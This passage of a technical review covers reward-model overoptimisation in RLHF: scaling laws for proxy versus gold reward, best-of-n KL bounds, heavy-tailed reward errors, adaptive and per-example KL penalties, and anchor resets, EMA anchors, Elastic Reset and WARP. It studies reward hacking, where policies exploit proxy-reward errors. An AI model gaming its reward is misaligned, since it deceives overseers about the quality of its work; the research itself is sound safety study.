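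Even the peak's rough location is harder to find. As the proxies got larger, c fell smoothly in the RL runs while a hardly changed, and the peak is very sensitive to c. In the example, lowering c from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises its height to 1.55. The policy's size seemed to matter much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better position and gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL. More labels also helped, once there were more than about 2,000. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped.

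Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every gain in proxy reward would be a gain in gold reward, and with equal variances that part would be half. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never turn down.

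Fresh labels should therefore help, and the RL formula gives a rough estimate of how much. If a team covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each round, the final gold reward rises by c·d·log k. This assumes that a and c stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The gain comes from the new labels. A 2026 gold-reward test of reference resets examines a different intervention, which replaces the anchor between rounds but keeps the old reward model.

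### Best-of-n as a comparison point

Best-of-n makes a useful baseline because its KL seems to need no measurement. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact value. The formula is accurate when the initial model is very unlikely to write the same response twice among its n samples. If there are only two possible responses, equally likely, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

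The three-response example from the start of the report shows the size of the error. With n = 4, the chance that all four samples are the wrong response A is 0.8⁴, or 0.41, so the average reward is 0.59. The true KL is 0.36 nats, but the formula gives 0.64. Best-of-4 is exactly on the ideal frontier, because picking at random among tied right answers keeps B three times as likely as C, as the tilted policy does. The formula would put it well below the frontier. The correction is small for long responses, which rarely repeat. Where it matters, it moves best-of-n to the left on the plot and makes it look better.

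In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold reward and to go past that peak. Best-of-n only chooses among responses generated by the initial model, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. PPO changes the policy a little at every step, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement presumably had no effect on the reward, so the PPO policies' proxy reward was probably well below the highest possible at their KL.

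When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against *proxy* reward instead of KL, best-of-n and RL looked much more alike, and RL peaked slightly higher. A best-of-n policy and a PPO policy that are both at 6 nats have therefore not undergone the same amount of optimisation. They conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it gives clean curves within one method.

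### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate experiment, where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. A stronger penalty gave more proxy reward at the same KL, as the theory of the tilted policy would suggest. This would have looked like a better frontier on a plot of proxy reward against KL.

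The penalty didn't measurably change the gold reward at a given KL. Runs with different penalties moved along the same gold curve, and those with stronger penalties settled at an earlier point, so stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL would have given about the same gold reward. The reason may be that the penalty discourages changes to the policy that don't raise the proxy reward, which leaves more of the KL for changes that do. If the extra proxy reward comes mostly from the proxy's errors, none of it appears in the gold reward. The team found that penalised runs had a strictly larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

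Any method that claims a better reward-KL frontier therefore needs to be tested on a reward that the policy didn't train on, because a real improvement on the proxy plot can disappear on the gold plot. If the penalty only decides where a run stops, then β is also less important than it looks, and a schedule for β is a way of choosing a stopping point. Its practical advantage is that the run settles there by itself.

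The experiment is a narrow basis for a general rule because it used only one size of policy and one size of proxy. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They noticed that PPO's clip, which slows the growth of KL indirectly, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why. If that is right, two ways of limiting a policy can lead to different gold rewards, and their effects aren't always the same as those of early stopping.

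### Later experiments with other gold rewards

DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall as PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to their results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n curve, did about as well, so the exact form of the RL curve is less certain than the existence of a peak.

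Improving the reward model does seem to delay the fall in gold reward. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, added a small network to a trained reward model. For each response, the network learns which scores are plausible and moves the original score towards the most plausible one. Their proxy had 44 million parameters, the gold model 7 billion and the policy 1.4 billion. Over 3,000 PPO steps at several penalty strengths, the corrected proxy led to a higher peak in gold reward than the plain proxy or an ensemble of proxies. All the methods ended in reward hacking, but it happened later with the corrected proxy. The advantage shrank at a penalty of 0.1, when no policy could move far. They track gold reward during training, so some of the delay could come from the policy moving more slowly. The higher peak is better evidence that the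 gold frontier improved.

A weaker penalty can also be better. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used an online version of DPO to train policies to write stories, and rated the stories with a gold model trained on Reddit votes. They lowered β in steps from 0.1 to 0.002, and the smallest value gave the highest gold rating. This fits the early-stopping account if every run was still on the rising part of the curve. But their KL values were smoothed, and they say the data don't establish a frontier.

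A gold model is a better check than the proxy, but the same experiments show that it has flaws too. At one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. In seven of eight comparisons, the gold model also gave higher ratings to policies whose proxy judges did not reason before their verdicts than to policies whose judges did. A different, larger judge preferred the first group's stories in only 42 of 80 cases.

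The largest revision of the 2022 result concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive two upper limits on the gain in gold reward, assuming that rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL of K can gain at most σ·√(2K). This formula was an approximation near the initial model in the first section, but for normal rewards it is a limit at every KL. The number of labels also limits the gain, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution is about σ·√(2·log 2M) above average. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

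So KL beyond about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, is wasted, and ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats. Taken literally, this means that doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. In this model the gain levels off but doesn't fall, because the proxy is the best estimate possible from the labels. A fall like the one Gao and colleagues saw requires a proxy with systematic errors.

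Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. √M explained only 80%. The results were similar for best-of-n and for the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt. They didn't train any policies, though. RL uses more KL than best-of-n, so log M is probably too strict a KL budget for a PPO run.

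### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a low KL may not prevent severe over-optimization of the proxy, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy's scores on the initial model's responses are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and true quality is light-tailed, the true quality of these policies is no better than the initial model's.

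A policy can raise its average proxy reward with little KL divergence by occasionally producing responses that the proxy overrates by a huge amount. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates a response from the reference policy by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses gains more than 1 in average proxy reward, at a KL of about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million responses, the gain is about the same and the KL is below 0.00003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, producing errors above 1,000 once in a thousand responses would require a KL of about 500 nats.

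The formula for the tilted policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Its normalising sum Z is the initial model's average of e^(r/β), which is then infinite however large β is. No best policy therefore exists, and the ideal frontier becomes a vertical line at zero KL. Real language models have a finite number of possible responses, so their rewards are bounded, but a reward can be close enough to heavy-tailed for the problem to appear.

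Current reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found mostly normal-looking distributions, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would badly overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02. A stronger search might find worse sequences. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the danger, but it also ignores real extremes, which matter in some tasks, such as training a trading agent rewarded by its profits.

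Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. This makes the 2022 curves harder to explain, because the gold reward in them eventually fell. Their favoured explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, since the features that fool a reward model tend to be ones that people dislike. In that case, neither the tails of the reward nor the KL divergence is enough to tell whether a policy has been optimised too far.

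### Whether KL measures what the policy has lost

Even with one algorithm, very different outcomes can occur at the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) replaced the penalty for moving away from the initial model with a bonus for randomness. With policies of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, KL grew steadily without immediate collapse. At 2.8 billion parameters, severe overoptimisation accompanied similar KL values. Tightening PPO's clip to as little as 0.0001 didn't prevent this overoptimisation, which supports the earlier point that limiting each update is no substitute for limiting the total change.

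Keeping the policy's KL from the initial model low should also preserve the model's other abilities. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At equal skill on the new task, the GRPO models had forgotten much less. KL from the initial model, measured only on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification task where they could train to convergence, it explained 96%, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58%.

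The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), which averages over the initial model's responses, whereas the frontier plot uses KL(π‖π₀). This makes sense because KL(π‖π₀) penalises the loss of old responses only lightly. In the small task the difference was slight, 96% against 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also built a set of supervised labels that solved the task with the least possible KL. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage seems to come from the policy it reaches rather than from RL itself.

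*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting, with a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Some models with a larger KL had forgotten less. The paper's KL estimates used 100 examples each, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, raise the more serious objection that averages hide the damage. They used RL to train vision-language models on one new domain at a time. Average scores on other benchmarks stayed flat, but scores on the worst-hit benchmarks, such as one for counting objects, fell by up to 67%. Every existing method they tried, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on some benchmark.

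Kumar and colleagues also ran a small image task with the same two datasets as Shenfeld and colleagues, where unpenalised GRPO cut accuracy on the old task from 89% to 17%. The results may differ because the networks started from different points. Shenfeld and colleagues' network had been trained on some of the new task before RL began, while Kumar and colleagues' network had been trained only on the old task. RL may cause little forgetting mainly when the initial model already gives the right answers a reasonable probability.

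The usual penalty compares the policy with the frozen initial model only on training prompts, so it can miss changes on other inputs. Kumar and colleagues instead penalise differences between the two models' predictions on sequences of random tokens, which they call "anchors". They also replace KL with a distance that treats words of similar meaning as close together. With this penalty, the largest drop in any benchmark score ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across three domains and three model sizes. According to their theory, random tokens can protect abilities unrelated to the new task, but protecting abilities close to it takes relevant examples.

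## Changing the strength of the penalty, and what moving the anchor amounts to in theory

Kumar and colleagues changed what the penalty measures, but most other proposals keep the KL penalty and change either its strength, β, or its anchor. In standard RLHF, a team chooses both before training and keeps them fixed.

### What a fixed β does

A fixed β determines where training stops. Exact optimisation moves along the frontier until one more nat of KL would add less than β to the average reward. Something similar happens in practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), which introduced APA, an alternative to PPO, compared penalty strengths of 0.1 and 1 on a model with 125 million parameters. The strength determined both the KL and the reward at which training converged. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning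 from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) criticise the penalty for slowing training and limiting how much the policy can learn.

β also puts a ceiling on KL. The initial model has a KL of zero, so its value of the objective is just its average reward. The best policy does at least as well, which means that

KL(π_β‖π₀) ≤ (gain in average reward) / β.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) uses this bound to argue that DPO can't do much damage to a model's stored knowledge unless training runs far past the optimum. The bound is loose, though. In the example with three responses, the gain at β = 0.5 is 0.45, so the bound is 0.90 nats, but the actual KL is 0.47. For small changes to the initial model, the actual KL is about half the bound. At β = 0.1, the bound is 8 nats and the actual KL is 1.61, because the policy has almost no reward left to gain.

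A team that picks β doesn't know in advance what KL it will get. The KL depends on the scale of the reward and on how much the rewards of the initial model's responses vary, so retraining the reward model can change the effective penalty even if β stays the same.

### Changing β during training

Ziegler and colleagues had a more practical problem with fixed penalties. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target for the KL and let a controller adjust β. At each step t it computes

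e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t),

where KL_t is the policy's current KL from the initial model. The clip limits the error to 20% of the target in either direction, so β can't change by more than 2% in one step.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, which the team used when training a model to write vivid descriptions, and β is 0.1. If the KL is 9 nats, it is 50% above the target. The clip reduces this error to 0.2, and β rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the KL at the next step is 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1, which is within the clip, and β rises to 0.102 × 1.01 = 0.10302. β is still rising although the KL is already falling, so the KL can drop below the target.

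Doubling β takes at least 35 steps, and increasing it tenfold takes at least 117. The style experiments had about 2,000 batches, so with one update per batch the controller had time to correct a bad starting value.

β stops changing only when the KL equals the target. If the optimisation is exact, β is then the slope of the frontier at that KL, and the policy is the one that a fixed penalty of the same strength would have produced. The controller's advantage is that it doesn't care about the scale of the reward: if every reward doubles, β ends up twice as large and the policy is the same. The rule has become a standard tool, and PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* implements it with a starting value, a target and a setting for how fast β adapts.

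The target KL is still a guess. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for descriptions and 10 for positive sentiment, but went back to a fixed β for summaries (0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts). Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that no single target would suit every reward model, because the KL at which gold reward peaks changes a lot as the reward model improves.

A target that is too high can also effectively remove the penalty, because the controller lowers β to raise the KL whenever it is below the target. In the three-response example, the KL never exceeds 1.61 nats under exact optimisation. With a target of 3 nats, β would fall by 2% at every step and be less than a thousandth of its starting value after 350 steps. By then the penalty would be too weak to discourage changes to the policy that don't affect reward.

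The experiments with APA show a different problem. When PPO was run with an adaptive controller and a starting β of 0.05, its reward began to fall midway through the run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* attributes this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term dominated the reward. A slow controller could easily cause that, because the policy overshoots the KL target while β is small, and the reward then falls as β keeps rising until the KL is back at the target. The fall isn't necessarily a worse trade-off, since the KL should be falling too, but a team that only watches the reward curve may think the run has broken.

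Another option is to change β on a schedule set in advance. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule in GraphDPO, a version of DPO that samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy, groups them by how correct they are, and trains the policy to score each response above all those in worse groups. The loss also has a separate KL term, whose coefficient rises and then decays to zero by the end of training.

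The initial model still affects training after that coefficient reaches zero, because GraphDPO scores a response by β · log(π/π₀), as DPO does, and keeps both this β and π₀ fixed. Once the better responses score well above the worse ones, the loss flattens, so further training changes the policy little. GraphDPO beat DPO and GRPO on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, but its loss differs from theirs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

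If the optimisation kept up exactly with a falling β, the policy would always equal the tilted policy for the current β and would move along the frontier towards higher KL. The final policy would depend only on the final β. A schedule can therefore improve the frontier only if the optimisation is imperfect, for example by preventing early damage that later training wouldn't repair.

### Choosing β after training

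Sweeping over β normally means training a model for each value. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that in the ideal case one trained model is enough. The ratio π_β/π₀ is e^(r/β) up to a constant, so raising it to a power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

π_(β/λ)(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ π_β(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]^λ.

The three-response example confirms this. At β = 0.5, the ratio is 0.44 for A and 3.24 for both B and C. Squaring these gives 0.19 and 10.5. Multiplying the squares by the initial probabilities and rescaling gives 0.068, 0.699 and 0.233, which matches the row for β = 0.25.

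Decoding-time realignment applies the formula one token at a time. The initial model and the trained model each compute logits (log-probabilities before normalisation) for the next token, which is sampled using λ times the trained model's logits plus 1 − λ times the initial model's. A λ of 0 gives the initial model, a λ of 1 gives the trained model, and a λ above 1 approximates the effect of a weaker penalty than the one used in training. The method is approximate because it normalises at every token, while the exact formula normalises once over whole responses.

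The approximation did well on Reddit summaries. Liu and colleagues trained a model at β = 0.1 and used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01, then trained a separate model at each of these penalties for comparison. An AI judge compared summaries of 1,000 posts, and the realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ well above 1. Both sets of models also showed that a penalty weaker than 0.1 would have been better. Win rates without KL values don't show whether the two kinds of model were at the same point on the frontier.

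The method runs two models, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find promising values of β and then retraining only at those. A large λ also magnifies whatever the trained model learned wrongly. In a task of rewriting lists of arguments as prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but λ = 5 produced arguments copied word for word with stray characters between them.

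### A different β for each example

Several variants of DPO vary β between training examples. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the preference pairs. They used a dataset of conversations in which the preferred and rejected responses are often close in quality, and a second version in which they widened the gap by replacing the rejected responses with a small model's answers. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33% with the close pairs, but raising β helped when the gap was wide. They argue that close pairs are informative and justify large updates, while a policy trained with a low β on pairs with a wide gap overfits.

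They considered giving each pair its own penalty,

β_i = β₀ · [ 1 + a · (M_i − M₀) ],

where M_i is the current difference between the two responses' DPO scores, M₀ is a running average of that difference, β₀ is the usual fixed value and a is between 0 and 1. Pairs that the policy already separates easily get a stronger penalty. With β₀ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, a pair whose difference is 0.4 above average gets a β of 0.12. Wu and colleagues judged this unstable, because single pairs are noisy and some are mislabelled. Their final method uses the average of M_i over a batch, which gives every pair in the batch the same β, and filters out extreme pairs first.

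*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β for each preference pair. It uses the logits of the current policy and the anchor to estimate the policy under a slightly higher or lower β, much as decoding-time realignment does. The adjustment depends on whether the log-ratio between the preferred and rejected responses changes monotonically with β. The paper reports a more efficient KL trade-off than relaxing the penalty equally for every pair.

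That result is surprising at first, because if optimisation is exact and the aim is the best average reward for a given average KL, no method can beat a single β for all prompts. Each prompt has its own frontier, and β is the frontier's slope at the point the policy reaches. Suppose the slope is 1 on one prompt and 0.25 on another equally common one. Moving a hundredth of a nat from the second to the first would lose 0.0025 of reward and gain 0.01, leaving average KL unchanged. Moving KL between prompts can keep raising average reward in this way until the slopes are equal. β is the Lagrange multiplier on the average KL constraint, and because there is only one constraint, the same β applies to every prompt.

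Using different penalties on different prompts can substantially lower the average reward for a given average KL. If two prompts are both like the three-response example, and β is 1 on one and 0.25 on the other, the average reward is 0.67 and the average KL is 0.69 nats. A single β of about 0.41 on both prompts gives the same average KL and an average reward of 0.74.

GRPO departs from this rule, probably unintentionally. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses but leaves the KL term alone. At any given point in training, this has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt that the policy gets right half the time and about 0.1 on one that it gets right 1% or 99% of the time. The penalty is therefore about five times weaker on these very hard or very easy prompts than on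 prompts the policy gets right half the time.

Varying β on purpose needs another justification, such as that the reward model may be less accurate on some prompts than on others. Suppose that on one prompt only half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, while on the other prompts all of it is. The best trade-off for the gold reward then uses twice the β on that prompt. Wu and colleagues make this kind of argument about noisy pairs. It probably also explains the 2025 result, since the adjustments there reflect how confusing a preference pair is, though imperfect optimisation could explain it too. Either way, the method needs a signal of where the reward is wrong, and the size of the DPO score is a rather indirect one.

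A team may also want something other than average reward. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, study pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses to a prompt is right. They prove that the best policy for pass@k with a KL penalty is an ordinary tilted policy whose penalty depends on the prompt:

β_eff(x) = β / [ k · (1 − p)^(k−1) ],

where p is the probability that the final policy answers that prompt correctly. The denominator is the rate at which pass@k rises with p, and it is small when p is already high. With k = 4 and β = 0.5, a prompt that the initial model gets right 20% of the time has an effective penalty of 0.81, and the final policy gets it right 46% of the time instead of the 65% that ordinary training would give. On a prompt that the initial model gets right 1% of the time, the effective penalty is 0.29, and the success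 rate rises to 24% instead of 7%.

Matrenok and colleagues turn this into a version of DPO by estimating the initial model's success rate on each prompt once, before training, and using it to set that prompt's β. On the usual plot of average reward against average KL, a policy trained this way should fall below one trained the ordinary way. That wouldn't be evidence against the policy, because the plot doesn't measure pass@k.

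### Resetting the anchor

Teams can also change the anchor. In a reference reset, they train for a while, replace the anchor with a copy of the current policy, and continue training. The policy can then move further than the original penalty would have allowed, which appears to avoid the limits of a fixed β.

The ideal case is easy to work out. Suppose that each round of training finds the exact optimum for its anchor. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · e^(r/β). The second has π₁ as its anchor, so it gives

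π₂ ∝ π₁ · e^(r/β) ∝ π₀ · e^(2r/β).

This is the tilted policy for a fixed anchor and a penalty of β/2. Each additional round adds r/β to the exponent, so k rounds with the anchor reset between them give the same policy as one round with the initial model as anchor and a penalty of β/k.

In the three-response example, the first round at β = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.351, 0.487 and 0.162. The second round multiplies the probabilities of B and C by e², which gives 0.351, 3.595 and 1.198. Dividing by their sum, 5.145, gives 0.068, 0.699 and 0.233. These are again the probabilities in the row for β = 0.25, with a reward of 0.93 and a KL of 1.27 nats.

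The KL that the training software reports during these rounds can be misleading. It is 0.47 nats at the end of the first round and only 0.23 at the end of the second, because the software now measures it from the new anchor. The two numbers add up to 0.70, well short of the 1.27 nats that separate the policy from the initial model. Any frontier plot for a moving anchor should therefore use the KL from the initial model, which has to be measured separately.

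If the team also retrains the reward model between rounds, the exponents still add. Two rounds with rewards r₁ and r₂ give π₀ · e^((r₁+r₂)/β), up to normalisation, which is the best policy for the average of the two rewards at a penalty of β/2. The old reward model's mistakes therefore still affect the policy, with half the weight in that average, even though the second round never uses that model.

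*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of anchor as a way to control regularisation. A frozen anchor keeps the policy near the initial model. Updating the anchor every round is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that limits each step but not the total distance, and its overall objective is to maximise the reward with no penalty.

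They compared the two by training a 7-billion-parameter model, which solves mathematics problems by writing code, with three rounds of a DPO-like method. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows the fixed-anchor penalty that would be equivalent in the ideal case.

| Anchor | β in each round | GSM8K | MATH | Equivalent fixed penalty |
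|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 77.5 | 46.1 | – |
| Frozen | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| Updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 | 0.17 |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 | 0.033 |
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 | 0.0033 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that updating the anchor works much better than freezing it. But they tested the frozen anchor only at β = 0.1, and the fair comparison for three rounds at β = 0.1 is a frozen anchor with β at about 0.033. Based on those two rows alone, the gain could come entirely from a weaker penalty.

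The ideal case can't fully explain the row for β = 0.5. Its equivalent fixed penalty is 0.17, stronger than the frozen anchor's 0.1, yet the model solved more problems. Part of the reason may be that real DPO runs don't reach the tilted policy. The pairs always put a correct solution above an incorrect one, so the result depends on when training stops, as in the film-review experiment. Each round also trained on fresh solutions from the latest models, so different settings led to different data. The experiment used only one model, with one run per setting, and a sweep over β with the frozen anchor would have been much more informative. Ackermann and colleagues later made this more careful comparison between resets and fixed penalties.

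### Blended and averaged anchors

A milder change is to keep some of the initial model in the anchor. Let the anchor for the next round be proportional to π₀^α · π_t^(1−α), where π_t is the current policy and α is between 0 and 1. Apart from a constant, the KL to this blend equals

α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t).

The second term penalises only the change since the last round, so it vanishes once the policy stops moving. This leaves a penalty of strength αβ on divergence from the initial model, and the policy settles at the optimum for that penalty.

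The policy approaches this point quickly unless α is small. With β = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the first four rounds are equivalent to fixed penalties of 0.5, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.27, and later rounds approach 0.25. Each round multiplies the remaining distance, measured in the reciprocal of the equivalent penalty, by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 gives the frozen anchor, and setting it to 0 gives a full reset, where αβ is zero and the policy never settles.

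An EMA anchor moves a little at every step. After each update, the new anchor's weights are 1 − μ times the old anchor's weights plus μ times the policy's, where the update rate μ is a small number such as 0.01. For a real network, the effect on the probabilities is complicated. It is simple for a *tabular softmax* policy, which has one adjustable logit for each response and no other weights. If every step finds the exact optimum for the current anchor, the policy's logits equal the anchor's plus r/β. The update then moves the anchor's logits by μ · r/β. After t updates, the policy's logits are the initial ones plus (1 + μt) · r/β, so the equivalent fixed penalty is

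β / (1 + μt).

With β = 0.5 and μ = 0.01, this is 0.25 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 400. The reward in the three-response example would rise from 0.65 to 0.93 and then to almost 1.

Real training takes one gradient step at a time instead of solving each subproblem. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) analyse this case, assuming that the reward gradient and the local sensitivity of the policy to its weights change slowly. They find that the lag, the difference between the policy's weights and the anchor's, grows at first and then settles at a constant value while the policy and the anchor both keep moving.

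Their equations also give the policy's speed in each direction in weight space. Let c be the learning rate times β times the sensitivity of the policy's output to changes in that direction. Once the lag has settled, the policy moves at a fraction μ/(μ + c) of the speed it would have without a penalty. With μ = 0.01 and c = 0.09, the fraction is a tenth. With a frozen anchor, μ is zero and so is the final speed. An EMA anchor therefore slows the policy but doesn't hold it in place. It slows the most sensitive directions most, so the policy may not follow the path it would take under a uniformly weaker penalty. Zhang and Ba also show that the lag is stable as long as c is below 2 − μ in every direction, and that it starts to oscillate when c exceeds 1 − μ.

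For exact optimisation, the four kinds of anchor compare as follows.

| Anchor | Equivalent fixed penalty | Where the policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen initial model | β | The optimum for β |
| Full reset after each round | β/k after k rounds | Only at the maximum reward |
| Blend with weight α on the initial model | αβ / (1 − (1−α)^k) after k rounds | The optimum for αβ |
| EMA with update rate μ | β/(1 + μt) after t steps | Only at the maximum reward |

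Every policy in the table is the initial model tilted by some multiple of the same reward, so all of them lie on the same ideal frontier as the fixed-penalty policies. If a moving anchor beats the best fixed β at the same KL, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out, such as imperfect optimisation, a network that can't represent the tilted policy, or errors in the reward that affect one training path more than another.

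With full resets or an EMA anchor, the policy keeps moving until it reaches the maximum reward, so the length of training replaces β as the main control. Doubling the number of rounds or steps therefore weakens the penalty. This may be what a team wants when the reward is verifiable and accurate, and some teams drop the penalty altogether. But a policy trained against a learned reward model will eventually pass the peak in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found, and this can't be detected from the KL to the latest anchor, which stays small throughout.

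## Averaging weights: Elastic Reset and WARP

An EMA anchor uses the average of past weights only to steer the policy, but that average is also a language model, and often a good one. Elastic Reset, which Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps an exponential moving average of the policy's weights during training. At regular intervals, it resets the policy to the average and the average to the initial model, then resumes training. These resets limit drift by changing the policy's weights directly, without including the average in the objective as an anchor would.

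Returning the average to the initial model at each reset limits how far the policy drifts. Suppose, as an invented example, that training moves the weights one unit per step in a constant direction, the average covers 1% of its distance to the policy at each step, and a reset comes every 100 steps. At the first reset, the policy is 100 units from the initial model and the average is 37 units away, so the policy falls back to 37. The next three resets leave it at 61, 76 and 85 units, and over many cycles its distance after each reset approaches 102. If the average were not returned to the initial model, the policy would gain another 37 units every cycle indefinitely. In this respect, Elastic Reset is closer to a blended anchor, which lets the policy settle, than to a full reference reset.

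Noukhovitch and colleagues tested the method on a small benchmark for translating through an intermediate language, on generating positive film reviews, and on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot for technical questions. Elastic Reset set a new best result on the translation benchmark, beat every baseline on film reviews, and produced a more capable and better aligned chatbot. The policy recovered quickly after each reset, and it reached a higher reward with less drift than the baselines in the same number of steps. Moving along a single frontier can't both raise reward and reduce drift, so the policy must have ended closer to the ideal frontier than the baselines did. However, the baselines might have caught up with more training steps.

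*WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) uses averaging at every stage of RLHF. It trains several policies with EMA anchors, merges them into one, moves the merged policy part of the way back towards its starting point, and repeats the cycle from there.

### The EMA anchor

Ramé and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, on conversation prompts with REINFORCE. They ran up to 9,000 training steps and measured reward and KL from the initial model every 100 steps. They give the anchor's update rate as μ = 0.1 in one passage and μ = 0.01 elsewhere, but μ = 0.1 is probably a slip, because they state in the appendix that all their EMA runs used μ = 0.01 and β = 0.1.

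They compared this anchor with a frozen one at several penalty strengths. With the frozen anchor, the reward levelled off near −0.62 at β = 0.1 and near −0.46 at β = 0.01. (The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, so a negative reward isn't bad in itself.) Without a penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps and the team stopped the run. At a given KL, the EMA anchor gave a higher reward than the frozen anchor, except at low KL, where the frozen anchor with β = 0.01 matched it.

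The two plateaus are little evidence about the quality of the frozen anchor, because a fixed β is supposed to stop training somewhere. The more interesting comparison is beyond the point where the β = 0.01 run stopped, but the only baseline for the EMA anchor there was the run with no penalty. That baseline was weak, since Gao and colleagues had already found that unpenalised runs get less proxy reward at the same KL.

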